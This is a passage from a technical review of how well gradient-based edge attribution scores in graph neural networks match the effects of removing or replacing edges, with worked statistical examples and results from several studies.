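Edges that cannot affect the prediction should be left out of the comparison. Suppose the six edges above were the only ones close enough to affect the prediction for a target paper, and the list also contained 94 more distant edges. All 94 would have a score and an effect of exactly zero. The Spearman correlation of absolute values would rise from 0.63 to more than 0.99, only because both methods give zero to the same distant edges. With signed values, it would fall from 0.60 to 0.35. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* excludes features with zero scores to prevent this inflation. In a graph, excluding edges by their distance from the target is safer, because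 inactive ReLU units can give a gradient of zero to an edge that matters.

### Averaging within cases or pooling them

With many cases, a researcher can calculate the correlation within each case and average the results, or pool all the edges and calculate a single correlation. The two results can disagree completely, as in this example of two graphs with three edges each.

| | Scores | Effects | Spearman |
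|---|---|---|---|
| Graph 1 | 1, 2, 3 | 3, 2, 1 | −1 |
| Graph 2 | 11, 12, 13 | 13, 12, 11 | −1 |
| Both pooled | all six | all six | 0.54 |

Within each graph, the scores rank the edges in the reverse order of their effects. But every edge in graph 2 has a higher score and a larger effect than every edge in graph 1, and this difference largely determines the pooled correlation. Pooled Pearson is even higher, at 0.95. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend across groups disappears or changes direction within each group. For this reason, *Walk the Talk?* (2025), a study of the explanations that language models give for their answers, computes a correlation for each question and then averages them. Explanations that give the wrong influences for every question are misleading, even if the pooled correlation is high.

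Such gaps also occur in real data. *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026) compared a language model's confidence in its answers with how much those answers depended on its written reasoning. The correlation was −0.97 across languages but averaged −0.01 within single languages. The paper notes that the two figures are compatible, because a cause that acts on a whole language would produce this pattern. Similarly, in a GNN, a molecule whose messages are all strong could have large gradients and large removal effects throughout, even if the gradients didn't show which of its bonds mattered most.

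Pooling can also hide good agreement. If graph 1 had scores of 1, 2 and 3 with effects of 10, 20 and 30, and graph 2 had scores of 10, 20 and 30 with effects of 1, 2 and 3, Spearman correlation would be 1 within each graph but −0.54 in the pooled list. Saturated probabilities can cause a similar problem.

The average within cases is the right measure for explaining single predictions. A pooled correlation is useful for other tasks, such as searching a thousand molecules for the most influential bonds or applying one cut-off to every graph. Rescaling each graph's values to run from 0 to 1, as Do and colleagues did with removal effects, eliminates the difference in level between graphs. Rescaling both lists in the table this way would make the pooled correlation −1, but it would also give full weight to graphs with only negligible effects.

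A study should state whether it calculated one correlation over all cases or averaged the correlations from each case. Shin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Faithful and Accurate Self-Attention Attribution for Message Passing Neural Networks*, tested scores calculated from attention weights on 100 target nodes per dataset. They weakened one edge at a time and reported the Pearson correlation between the scores and the drop in the predicted class's probability. The main text does not specify which method they used, so a high correlation could mean either that the scores are higher for the more influential edges around each node or that they are higher around nodes where weakening an edge has a large effect.

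### The spread over cases

A mean Spearman correlation of 0.6 could come from cases that are all close to 0.6, or from perfect agreement in 80% of cases and complete reversal in the other 20%. The difference matters a great deal to someone with a single molecule to explain. Studies should therefore show the distribution, or at least report a measure of spread. He and colleagues give the standard deviation over test cases for some of their comparisons, and Im and colleagues plot the correlation for every text. *DifFRACT* (2026), which traces influences inside an image generator, reports a mean of 0.68 and a median of 0.69 over its graphs. These values are close, which suggests that a few extreme cases did not determine the mean, but the spread could still be wide.

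Some of the spread is due to chance, especially in small graphs. For random scores, the standard deviation of Spearman's correlation is $1/\sqrt{n-1}$, or 0.45 for six edges. About 12% of random orderings would have a correlation of at least 0.60, the value in the first example. The correlation is undefined when all effects in a case are equal, and dropping such cases without reporting their number can make the average look more representative than it is.

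### Random scores and simpler rivals

A value of 0.75 is hard to judge without knowing what random scores would achieve. Their expected value is 0 for Pearson and Spearman, 0.5 for AUROC and $k/n$ for precision among the top $k$. The other two measures have no fixed baseline. In the six-edge example, four of the effects are positive, so calling every edge supportive would get four signs right, as many as the gradient did. For lists without negative numbers, the cosine is high even when the scores carry no information. For example, He and colleagues include one mask of random numbers between 0 and 1 and another that gives every edge the same value. In a large graph, the cosine between them is about 0.87.

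The random baseline also shows how noisy a measure is. Shin and colleagues also used AUROC to test whether the scores could identify the edges whose weakening changed the predicted class. Their random scores had Pearson correlations between −0.08 and 0.06, but AUROC values from 0.13 to 0.76. Such a wide range is unsurprising if very few edges changed a prediction. With one such edge, a random AUROC is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and with 20, its standard deviation is still about 0.06.

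A stricter test compares the attributions with a simple score that should also have some predictive value. Im and colleagues used the size of each internal change as this score. Its correlation with the effect of the change had medians of 0.36 and 0.53 in two models, compared with 0.58 and 0.68 for integrated gradients (IG). Most of IG's apparent success in the second model could therefore be achieved without gradients. For edges in a GNN, the simple score could be the distance from the target or the length of the message vector.

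### Noise and ties

If repeating a removal gives a different effect, effects smaller than that difference cannot be meaningfully ranked. Dhawan ran every intervention three times. Between runs, the full rankings had a Spearman correlation of at least 0.982, and the sets of the 20 and 40 largest effects were identical. Dhawan therefore interprets the large effects but not the order of those near zero.

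Repeating a run on the same machine can miss errors that recur each time, so it helps to also compare against a known answer. GIN provides one for Di Mauro and colleagues, because structural deletion and message suppression must give the same output. The largest difference they found in the logit was 0.000009, which suggests that effects of about that size are rounding noise. A one-layer linear model can test the rest of the procedure, since its edge gradients and removal effects must agree exactly. For IG, doubling the number of steps and comparing the two rankings shows how much of the order is numerical error.

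In Spearman correlation, tied values usually each get the average of their ranks. In the first example, two edges tie for last place when ranked by absolute value, so each gets a rank of 5.5. The correlation is then the Pearson correlation of the ranks. Selecting the top $k$ edges requires breaking the ties. Di Mauro and colleagues break them by edge index, which makes the result reproducible but could favour one method if a dataset lists its important edges first. They repeated the analysis with 20 random tie-breaks, and none of their conclusions changed.

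### Training seeds as replicates

If a single trained model processes fifty test graphs, a quirk in its weights can affect the results on all of them, so the graphs are not independent evidence about the architecture. Retraining with a different random seed, which sets the initial weights and often the data split, produces a new replicate.

For example, suppose that a study explains 50 graphs in each of 10 trained models. The average correlation varies between models with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the correlations for single graphs vary within a model with a standard deviation of 0.2. Treating all 500 cases as independent gives a standard error of 0.010, while the correct value is

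$$\sqrt{\frac{0.1^2}{10} + \frac{0.2^2}{500}} = 0.033.$$

More graphs reduce only the second term, which is already small.

Di Mauro and colleagues average the results over graphs within each model, then over four network depths within each seed. This gives one value per seed, and they use these ten values for all their statistics. They compute confidence intervals by repeatedly resampling the ten values with replacement. To test whether an average differs from zero, they compare it with the averages from all 1,024 ways of assigning plus and minus signs to the ten values. The smallest p-value this test can produce is about 0.002. Someone checking one particular model before using it needs no other seeds and can use the test graphs as replicates.

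### Deletion fidelity

Many studies of GNN explanations test a ranking in a different way: they remove the top-ranked edges together and record how far the output changes. This is deletion fidelity. Di Mauro and colleagues define the change after removing the top fraction $q$ of a ranking, and summarise it by the area under the curve up to half of the edges:

$$F(q) = \Phi(G) - \Phi(G \setminus U_q), \qquad F = \int_0^{0.5} F(q)\,dq.$$

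Here $\Phi$ is the output functional and $U_q$ is the set of removed edges. The curve is evaluated in steps of 10%, which takes six forward passes per ranking, however many edges the graph has.

In the six-edge example, suppose that the effects of removing several edges add up. Removing edges in the order of their gradient scores changes the output by 12, 11 and 13 after one, two and three removals, which gives an area of 4.9. Ordering the edges by true effect would give 5.9, and random orders would average 1.5. Reversing the gradient's order for the last three edges would lower Spearman from 0.60 to 0.14 but leave the area at 4.9, because the test removes only the first three. Deletion fidelity is therefore appropriate when only the top of the ranking matters, but a good result does not show that the remaining scores predict removal effects. The effects of real edges also may not add up,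 so the area can depend on interactions between edges that single removals do not measure.

The area has the units of the output and no fixed maximum, so a large value may only mean that the model produces large logits. In *Measuring What Matters*, Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues (2026) put the curve on a common scale with pertinence, the share of steps at which the output falls further than it does when edges are removed in random order. They average this over 30 to 100 random orders, stopping when the estimate is stable, and remove only edges that can affect the target. A random ranking should score 0.5, but ties count as failures, so GraphMask's score of 0.43 in node classification need not mean that its edge scores were worse than random.

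Removing a set of edges can also be the wrong test for an explanation that is meant to be sufficient by itself. Shanklin and colleagues distinguish comprehensiveness, the drop in the output when the selected elements are removed, from sufficiency, the drop when only the selected elements remain. If either of two groups of atoms is enough to classify a molecule as mutagenic, keeping only one group preserves the prediction, but removing that group changes little. The group therefore does well on sufficiency and badly on comprehensiveness, and removing any one of its bonds may barely change the output.

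## How well gradient scores track removal in trained graph neural networks

Gradients are guaranteed to match removal effects only in simple models, so researchers have to measure the agreement in trained networks. The most direct comparison is by He and colleagues, who computed edge gradients and removal effects for the same edges. Other researchers have weakened edges instead of removing them, or removed many edges at once, which gives less information about any single edge.

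He and colleagues trained GCNs, GATs (the GATv2 variant, with four attention computations per layer) and GINs, each with one to five layers, on eight datasets, for a total of 120 networks. Five of the datasets are for node classification: the citation graphs Cora and Citeseer, and Cornell, Texas and Wisconsin, which are small graphs of linked university web pages. The other three are for graph classification: the molecular datasets MUTAG and PROTEINS, and Graph-SST2, which represents sentences as graphs. They also used synthetic tasks with known correct evidence. They measured agreement by cosine similarity, averaged over the test cases.

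### Removing an edge from one layer

The simplest synthetic task uses a graph with 2,000 nodes, of which 10 are red, 10 are blue and the rest are grey. A one-layer linear model adds up the messages and predicts whether a node has more red or more blue neighbours. Gradients and removal effects are identical in such a model, so the task only tests whether the scores make sense, and they do. For a node with more red neighbours, gradients are positive for edges from red nodes, negative for edges from blue nodes and close to zero for edges from grey nodes.

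When He and colleagues added green as a third class, the negative scores disappeared. The model can now compute the output for "red" from the red neighbours alone. Removing an edge from a blue node would then leave the red logit unchanged but increase its margin over the blue logit. A researcher who reads only the target logit would miss this effect, whether they use gradients or removal.

The second task, Infection, needs several layers and a nonlinearity. The model predicts how many steps a node is from the nearest infected one, in random graphs of 1,000 nodes with 50 infected. He and colleagues trained a four-layer GraphSAGE model with summed messages and ReLU, and it classified every node in the test graph correctly. With separate gates for each layer, they report very high similarity between gradients and removal effects in all four layers. Theory does not guarantee this result, because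 a removal can switch ReLU units on or off.

He and colleagues also report that layerwise gradients approximate layerwise removals in the networks trained on real data, across all three architectures. But their averages combine all the layers of a network, and agreement can be easy to achieve in the last one. In a GCN without an activation after its last layer, the logits are a linear function of that layer's messages, so gradients and removals must agree exactly there if the degree coefficients stay fixed. With a similarity of 1 in that layer, a two-layer GCN would average 0.9 even if the similarity in its first layer were 0.8.

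### Removing an edge from every layer

There is less evidence about removing a citation or a bond from all layers at once. For the real datasets, He and colleagues compared both edge gradients and removal effects with a third list, Positive Gradients, in which an edge scores 1 if its gradient is positive and 0 otherwise. These comparisons do not show how similar the gradients and removal effects are to each other.

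The six-edge example from the previous section illustrates the problem. The cosine between the gradient scores and Positive Gradients is 0.73, and the cosine between the removal effects and Positive Gradients is 0.59. If $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are the angles with these cosines, the angle $\theta$ between gradients and removal effects satisfies

$$\cos(\theta_1 + \theta_2) \;\le\; \cos\theta \;\le\; \cos(\theta_1 - \theta_2).$$

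The two values therefore allow any cosine from −0.12 to 0.98. The cosine in the example is 0.89, but this cannot be inferred from the comparison with Positive Gradients.

On Infection, He and colleagues compared gradients directly with whole-edge removals, among six kinds of scores. Their discussion focuses on a different method, GNNExplainer, which learns a weight between 0 and 1 for each edge by gradient descent. GNNExplainer works by changing the graph, but it is not an independent check on gradients. He and colleagues show that if an edge's gradient has the same sign at every gate value, training pushes that edge's weight towards 1 or 0, depending on the sign. The cosine similarity between GNNExplainer and Positive Gradients was 0.998 in the task with red and blue nodes and 0.85 on Infection.

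Agreement between GNNExplainer and edge gradients is therefore weak evidence that either method predicts removal effects. GNNExplainer also gives a weight of about zero both to edges that oppose the prediction and to irrelevant edges. In the two-colour task, He and colleagues recovered this distinction by running GNNExplainer again for the opposite class and subtracting the result. The difference had a cosine similarity of 0.97 with the raw gradients.

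### Gradients that change sign as the gate closes

When He and colleagues varied the gates on whole edges in steps of 0.05, few gradients changed sign in node classification, but almost all did in graph classification. A gradient can have the wrong sign only if it changes sign as the gate varies, so wrong signs in node classification can be no more common than sign changes, including any that the steps missed.

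For graph classification, the same argument gives no useful limit. Suppose the output is $F(g) = (g - c)^2$, where $g$ is the gate and $c$ is between 0 and 1. The gradient changes sign at $c$ and is positive at the open gate.

| Turning point $c$ | Gradient at the open gate | Removal effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.7 | 0.6 | −0.4 |

The gradient changes sign in both rows, but it predicts the wrong sign for the removal effect only in the second. Even if almost all gradients in a trained model changed sign, most could still predict the right sign, or most could be wrong. Comparing the signs of the gradients with the signs of the removal effects would show which is true.

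In most networks, more gradients changed from positive to negative as the gate closed than from negative to positive. For an edge whose gradient changed from positive to negative, the output first falls and then rises as the gate closes, with a local minimum where the gate is partly open.

Layer normalization may also contribute to the difference between the two tasks. He and colleagues used it in their graph classifiers, where it shifts and rescales vectors to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. This can reverse a gradient even without any other nonlinearity. For example, suppose a node's vector is (2, 1, 0) and the 2 comes from a message on one edge. As the gate on that edge closes, the first entry falls to 1 and then to 0. The third entry receives nothing from the message, but normalization changes it too.

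| Gate | Vector | Third entry after normalization |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1, 0) | −1.22 |
| 0.5 | (1, 1, 0) | −1.41 |
| 0 | (0, 1, 0) | −0.71 |

If the model's output is this third entry, the edge gradient is 0.41 but the removal effect is −0.52. The positive gradient makes the edge appear to support the prediction, but removing the edge raises the output.

### Weakening an edge in attention models

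Shin and colleagues tested GATT, an edge score calculated from attention weights. For each route by which an edge's message can reach the target, they multiply the edge's attention weight by all the later weights on the route, then add up the products. In their example, an edge into the target has a weight of 0.25 in the last layer and 0.9 in the first. The message from the first layer must then pass through the target's self-loop, which has a weight of 0.25, so the score is 0.25 + 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.475.

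In a simplified model where every node has the value 1 and each layer only averages its inputs with fixed attention weights, GATT equals the edge gradient for a gate placed after the softmax and shared by all layers. In a real model, the gradient also depends on the content of the messages and can be negative, while GATT is always positive.

The test used models with two or three layers on seven datasets. Shin and colleagues took one edge at a time and set its attention score to zero before the softmax. They did this instead of removing the edge because removal might produce a graph unlike any the model saw in training. But setting the score to zero weakens an edge only if the score was positive.

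| Original score | Attention weight | Weight after setting the score to zero |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.87 | 0.47 |
| 0 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| −2 | 0.02 | 0.11 |

The edge with a score of 0 does not change, so its measured effect is zero however much the prediction depends on it. The edge with a score of −2 becomes almost seven times as strong. The measured effects can therefore differ from removal effects in both size and sign.

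In the original GAT, the Pearson correlation between GATT and the drop in the predicted class's probability ranged from 0.69 to 0.88 across datasets and depths, but in GATv2 it was only 0.03 to 0.27. The table shows results for two-layer models on four of the datasets. Pubmed and Arxiv are citation graphs, and the AUROC measures how well the scores identify edges whose change altered the predicted class.

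| Dataset | Model | Pearson | Spearman | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer | GAT | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| Citeseer | GATv2 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.98 |
| Pubmed | GAT | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.99 |
| Pubmed | GATv2 | 0.06 | −0.03 | 1.00 |
| Arxiv | GAT | 0.78 | 0.26 | 0.99 |
| Arxiv | GATv2 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| Wisconsin | GAT | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Wisconsin | GATv2 | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.85 |

On Pubmed, GATT found nearly all the edges in GATv2 that could change the prediction, but its overall ranking of the edges was no better than random. The Spearman correlation on Arxiv was low even in the original GAT. These scores may be good enough for finding the few edges that decide a prediction, but not for ordering the others.

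Shin and colleagues attribute the gap between the two architectures to GAT's fixed ranking of senders, which makes its attention weights more predictable. The gap could also come partly from the test itself, which resets scores to zero instead of removing edges. The original GAT applies LeakyReLU as the last step in computing the score, which shrinks negative values towards zero, so resetting them changes little. GATv2 applies LeakyReLU earlier and can produce strongly negative scores, and resetting these to zero strengthens the edge. Repeating the test with actual removals would show how much of the gap remains.

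When Shin and colleagues increased the number of attention heads per layer from one to eight in three-layer GATs, the correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.70 on Cora and from 0.85 to 0.60 on Pubmed. It stayed above 0.8 in two-layer models. They averaged the attention weights across heads before calculating GATT, so the score doesn't reflect differences between heads.

In these experiments, Shin and colleagues compared GATT only with random scores and with attention weights averaged over the layers, so the results don't show how well an actual gradient would have done. They tested gradient methods separately, on synthetic data.

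### Recovering a planted structure

In that test, Shin and colleagues used three-layer models and measured how well each score identified the edges that the dataset builders had planted as the correct explanation. BA-Shapes is a random graph with 80 small house-shaped groups of nodes attached, and its planted edges are the edges of the houses. In Infection, the planted edges are those on the path from the nearest infected node to the target. The table shows the AUROC.

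| Score | BA-Shapes, GAT | BA-Shapes, GATv2 | Infection, GAT | Infection, GATv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.89 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| GATT | 0.96 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.86 |

Saliency usually means the absolute value of the gradient, and guided backpropagation is a variant that drops negative values during the backward pass. Saliency was far better than integrated gradients (IG) at finding planted edges on BA-Shapes, but IG was better on Infection, so neither method is generally better at this task.

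IG's poor result on BA-Shapes does not show that it predicts removal effects badly. A model may recognise a house from only some of its edges, in which case the benchmark penalises a method for correctly scoring the other edges near zero. Some edges of a house may also count against the predicted class. A signed score would rank these last, while an absolute score could rank them near the top. This may be why saliency did so much better on BA-Shapes.

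Higher accuracy did not make the planted edges easier to find either. On Infection, GATv2 classified 99.9% of the test nodes correctly and GAT classified 92.7%, but every score in the table was worse at finding the path in GATv2 than in GAT.

He and colleagues used gradients to look for whole paths in their own Infection model. They scored each path by multiplying the derivatives along it and the features of its starting node, and selected the highest-scoring path. For nodes with a single correct path, this method found it 99% of the time, compared with 91% for an earlier method that replaces some of the products with averages. The gradients in this model contained the relevant information, but finding the right path does not show that the individual edge scores match the removal effects.

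### Removing the top-ranked edges together

Nerini and colleagues tested eight explanation methods on two-layer GCNs and GATs, with 100 predictions for each combination of task and dataset. They removed edges in order of score until the prediction changed or they had removed 100 edges. The table gives each method's pertinence, which should be 0.5 for a random order.

| Score | Node classification | Link classification | Node regression | Link regression |
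|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.87 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Gradient times input | 0.86 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Saliency | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.60 |

For the regression tasks, in which the model predicts a number instead of a class, Nerini and colleagues used only two datasets, a modified set of film ratings and an entirely synthetic one. They caution that the strong influence of the edges may be specific to such data. The values close to 1 therefore do not show that gradients generally work better in regression.

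Gradient times input and saliency use the same derivative when every edge has an input of 1, so the gap between them probably arises because saliency ignores the sign. Removing an edge that opposes the prediction raises the output, so ranking such edges near the top reduces the measured drop. In the six-edge example, the drops after one, two and three removals are 12, 7 and 6 when edges are ranked by absolute score, and 12, 11 and 13 when they are ranked by signed score. The second and third drops are smaller with absolute scores because the edge ranked second strongly opposes the prediction.

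Integrated gradients tracked removal only slightly better than gradient times input, although they took 0.93 seconds per explanation in node regression, compared with 0.02 seconds for gradient times input. The difference was small even though these GCNs and GATs are not guaranteed to meet the conditions under which the two methods rank edges identically.

Pertinence also measures how often a removal order beats a random one, but not by how much. In node classification, changing the prediction took an average of 37 removals with IG and 42 with saliency, so the practical difference is smaller than it appears from their scores of 0.87 and 0.68.

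Guo and colleagues used saliency in a different test of node classifiers. They selected the top 10% of edges within two steps of the target and measured the comprehensiveness ($\mathrm{Fid}^+$, ideally high) and sufficiency ($\mathrm{Fid}^-$, ideally low) of this selection. They combined the two in a harmonic mean,

$$\mathrm{char} = \frac{2\,\mathrm{Fid}^+\,(1-\mathrm{Fid}^-)}{\mathrm{Fid}^+ + (1-\mathrm{Fid}^-)},$$

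subtracted the value for randomly selected edges and multiplied the difference by 100. The table gives this lift over random for three architectures. WikiCS is a graph of linked Wikipedia articles, and the last two datasets come from online shops.

| Model | Cora | Citeseer | WikiCS | Elec-Computers | Elec-Photo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 11.6 | 5.4 | 23.7 | 16.1 | 16.5 |
| GAT | 11.3 | 3.4 | 25.8 | 8.1 | 9.6 |
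| GraphSAGE | 30.2 | 12.0 | 51.8 | 25.7 | 24.8 |

Saliency was better than random in every cell, but the lift also depends on how much the model uses its edges. If removing the top edges lowers the confidence by 0.40, removing random edges lowers it by 0.08, and $\mathrm{Fid}^-$ is zero in both cases, the lift is 42. If the model relies mostly on node features and the two drops are only 0.05 and 0.01, the lift is 8. The selected edges have five times the effect of random ones in both models, so a lower lift does not necessarily mean that the gradients were worse at identifying the important edges.

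### Architecture, depth, task and dataset

Guo and colleagues' results are good evidence that architecture affects the lift. They trained every model with five random seeds, and on Cora the difference between GraphSAGE and the GCN was far larger than the variation between seeds (standard deviations of 0.7 and 2.2). The cause is unclear, because GraphSAGE may depend more on its edges. On Citeseer, the GCN's standard deviation of 5.7 was larger than its mean lift of 5.4, so the ranking of the models there is much less certain.

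The evidence for comparing architectures in the study by He and colleagues is weaker, because they trained only one network for each combination of architecture, depth and dataset. Some networks also learned little or nothing. Three GATs, with five layers on PROTEINS and with four and five layers on Graph-SST2, had an AUROC of exactly 50%, the level of chance. If such a model gives the same output for every graph, all its removal effects are zero and the cosine is undefined. Because these failures occurred only in deep GATs, readers could also mistake them for an effect of depth on the gradients.

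Apart from such failures, the evidence on depth is mixed. In node classification, He and colleagues found slightly more sign changes as the networks became more nonlinear. In Shin and colleagues' single-head GATs, adding a third layer raised the correlation between GATT and the measured effects on three datasets and lowered it on four. Comparing two layers with three doesn't show what happens in deeper networks, and the result might differ for actual gradients.

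Differences between datasets are also hard to separate from differences in how well the models learned. He and colleagues' networks were between 80% and 84% accurate on Cora but only between 24% and 65% accurate on Texas, which has five classes. The Texas accuracies are all multiples of 1/37, which suggests a test set of only 37 pages. With so few pages, a few unusual ones could noticeably change an average.

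The largest task-related difference in He and colleagues' sign-change test is between node and graph classification, but the graph classifiers also use pooling and layer normalization and work on different data. Training the same graph classifiers with and without layer normalization, then removing each edge, would show how much of the difference is due to normalization and how many sign changes lead to a wrong prediction.

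## Fitting the gradient score to the kind of removal

A gradient score estimates the effect of one specific change to the model. If the gate comes after the normalisation, the score estimates the effect of suppressing a message. Even if that estimate is accurate, it can be a poor predictor of the effect of deleting the edge. Two experiments from 2026 measured how much such a mismatch matters. One removed individual connections from a network modelled on the fruit fly's visual system, and the other removed groups of edges from trained GNNs.

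### What takes the place of a removed message

A removed message can be replaced with values other than zero or an average. Research on the internal components of language models, where removal is called ablation, uses a range of replacements. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, compared them on sentences in which one person gives something to another and GPT-2 has to supply the recipient's name. They ablated one component at a time and measured how much the model's predictions changed. The last column shows how closely each method's ranking of the components matched the ranking from counterfactual ablation.

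| Method | What replaces the component's value | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | Zero | 0.590 |
| Mean ablation | Its average over many inputs | 0.825 |
| Resample ablation | Its value on another input, chosen at random | 0.828 |
| Optimal ablation | The constant that does the least damage | 0.907 |
| Counterfactual ablation | Its value on a matched input with different names | 1 |

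These correlations compare two rankings from exact measurements, not gradients. Even a score that ranked the effects of zeroing perfectly would therefore have a correlation of only 0.59 with the effects of counterfactual ablation.

Li and Janson explain the differences by dividing the damage into deletion, the loss of the information in the original value, and spoofing, the effect of false information in the new value. For example, a GNN node that always receives messages near 5 from a certain kind of neighbour may react strongly to a 0, which adds to the effect of losing the message. For the median component, optimal ablation did only 11% as much damage as zero ablation, so by this reasoning most of the damage from zeroing was spoofing. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) also calls zero an arbitrary value, and therefore repeats its main experiments with mean ablation.

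Even the number of inputs in an average can affect the score. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) tested how well a small part of GPT-2 reproduces the whole model's behaviour when averages replace everything else. The score rose steadily with the number of texts averaged and was lower with resampled values than with averages.

Gradient scores also need to match the kind of removal they are checked against. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) measures effects by zeroing, so it uses zero as the baseline for the gradient methods it compares. In *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), gradient methods that did well when the original values were replaced with values from another input did much worse when the replacements were zeros.

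### A network wired like the fly's visual system

Dhawan studied the problem in flyvis, a network whose wiring follows the fruit fly's connectome, the map of connections between its neurons. Flyvis has about 45,000 neurons of 64 types, and its developers trained it to estimate motion in videos. It closely resembles a GNN because each neuron adds up weighted signals from the neurons connected to it and computes a new state. *Structure alone supports efficient visual computation in the Drosophila visual system* (Correig-Fraga, Guimerà and Sales-Pardo, 2026) describes its own connectome model as a message-passing network.

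Flyvis still differs from a standard GNN. It is recurrent, so the same neurons update repeatedly as the video plays, and its graph is the same for every input. It also has only 604 learned connection strengths, each shared by all connections from one cell type to another. Dhawan removed these connection classes one at a time. The network has about 1.5 million individual connections, so each removal took out roughly 2,500 on average.

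Because each neuron sums its inputs and the strengths do not depend on what else is connected, zeroing a class has the same effect as deleting it, as in GIN. The interventions therefore differ only in what replaces the missing signal, or current:

- **Zero:** nothing replaces it.
- **Held-out mean:** the connection's average current over six other videos, which show motion in three other directions.
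- **Counterfactual:** the connection's current at the same moment in the video for the other behaviour.

The two behaviours are responses to moving stripes. In the first video, the stripes move normally, and the output is the estimated motion in the true direction. In the second, the stripes swap black and white at every step, which makes them appear to move backwards, and the output is the estimated backward motion. Dhawan measured all 604 effects for both behaviours in ten trained models.

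The average comes from held-out videos because an average over the test video still contains information about that video, so replacing a connection's current with it removes only part of what the connection contributed. Effects measured with the two kinds of average had a mean Spearman correlation of 0.785 for the first behaviour and 0.699 for the second. The choice between zero, held-out mean and counterfactual replacement also changed which connections ranked highest. On average, only 6.6 of the 20 connections with the largest effects were the same under all three for the first behaviour, and 5.3 for the second.

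### Two first-order scores

The plain edge gradient for a connection class estimates the effect of zeroing it. If $M$ is the output and $w_j$ the strength of class $j$, closing a gate on the class has the first-order effect

$$s_j^{\text{zero}} = w_j\,\frac{\partial M}{\partial w_j}.$$

Replacement also adds a current $r_j$ to the receiving neurons. To account for it, Dhawan subtracts the estimated effect of that current:

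$$s_j^{\text{replace}} = w_j\,\frac{\partial M}{\partial w_j} - \Big\langle \frac{\partial M}{\partial x},\, r_j \Big\rangle.$$

Here $x$ is the input to the neurons, and the angle brackets mean multiplying the two quantities for each neuron at each moment and adding up the products. Both derivatives come from the same backward pass, so the second score needs little extra computation once the replacement currents are known.

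In the simplest case, the first score is the gradient times the current value, and the second is the gradient times the difference between the current value and its replacement. The table shows four made-up edges.

| Connection | Gradient | Current | Mean current | Score for zeroing | Score for replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 6 | 1 | 12 | 10 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 4.5 | 8 | −1 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
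| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Connection 2 carries a strong current that is about the same in every video. Zeroing the current would disturb the network a lot, while replacing it with its average has a small effect of the opposite sign. Connection 1 ranks first in both columns, but the Spearman correlation between the columns is only 0.2.

*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves a similar result for an idealised model. The effect of replacing a component's value depends on its weight times the difference between the new and current values, while the effect of zeroing it depends on its weight times the current value. Neither quantity bounds the other. In some cases, replacing any single component reverses the model's decision, but zeroing a single component never does.

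### The cost of a mismatch in flyvis

Dhawan tested each score against the exhaustive removals. For each behaviour, the table gives the mean Spearman correlation over the ten models. AUROC and precision, averaged over both behaviours, measure how well the scores identify the 20 connections with the largest effects. "First-order" refers to the scores above.

| Score | Built for | Tested against | Spearman, first behaviour | Spearman, second behaviour | AUROC | Precision at 20 |
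|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-order | zero | zero | 0.900 | 0.886 | 0.927 | 0.500 |
| First-order | zero | held-out mean | 0.190 | 0.062 | 0.933 | 0.485 |
| First-order | held-out mean | held-out mean | 0.884 | 0.860 | 0.970 | 0.655 |
| First-order | zero | counterfactual | 0.279 | −0.033 | 0.943 | 0.480 |
| First-order | counterfactual | counterfactual | 0.813 | 0.762 | 0.961 | 0.570 |
| IG | zero | zero | 0.777 | 0.614 | 0.936 | 0.473 |
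| IG | zero | held-out mean | 0.122 | 0.007 | 0.918 | 0.440 |
| IG | held-out mean | held-out mean | 0.565 | 0.385 | 0.947 | 0.505 |
| IG | zero | counterfactual | 0.218 | −0.061 | 0.927 | 0.453 |
| IG | counterfactual | counterfactual | 0.638 | 0.118 | 0.948 | 0.490 |

The first three rows contain the main result. First-order scores for zeroing ranked the effects of zeroing very well but had almost no correlation with the effects of mean replacement. Once Dhawan subtracted the replacement term, the correlation returned to nearly its original level. Random variation cannot explain the drop, because repeated calculations of the scores gave almost identical rankings. Subtracting the term also raised the correlation among the 100 connections with the largest effects, from 0.13 to 0.78.

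The mismatch did much less harm to the search for the most influential connections. AUROC was above 0.91 in every row, and precision was between 0.44 and 0.66. A first-order score for zeroing found about 10 of the 20 connections with the largest effects under mean replacement, and the rebuilt score found 13. A mismatched score can therefore still produce a useful shortlist for exact testing, but it should not be used to estimate how much each connection matters.

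A high Spearman correlation did not guarantee a good shortlist either. In the first row, the correlation was about 0.9, but the score found only half of the top 20. This is probably because a first-order estimate is least reliable for large changes, so its errors affect the top of the ranking most.

The choice of intervention can also make gradients wrongly appear to miss inhibitory connections more often than others. With the leaky average as ground truth and scores built for zeroing, inhibitory connections made up 56% of the important connections that IG missed and 63% of those that the first-order score missed. With held-out averages and matching scores, the shares were 44% and 50%, close to the inhibitory share of all important connections, 43–46%. Both the ground truth and the scores changed between these comparisons, so it is unclear how much each contributed to the false pattern.

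### Why integrated gradients did worse

In flyvis, IG had a lower Spearman correlation than the first-order score in every matched comparison, even though IG uses gradients from 20 points along a path and the first-order score uses only one. For zeroing, IG's correlations were 0.777 and 0.614, compared with 0.900 and 0.886 for the first-order score.

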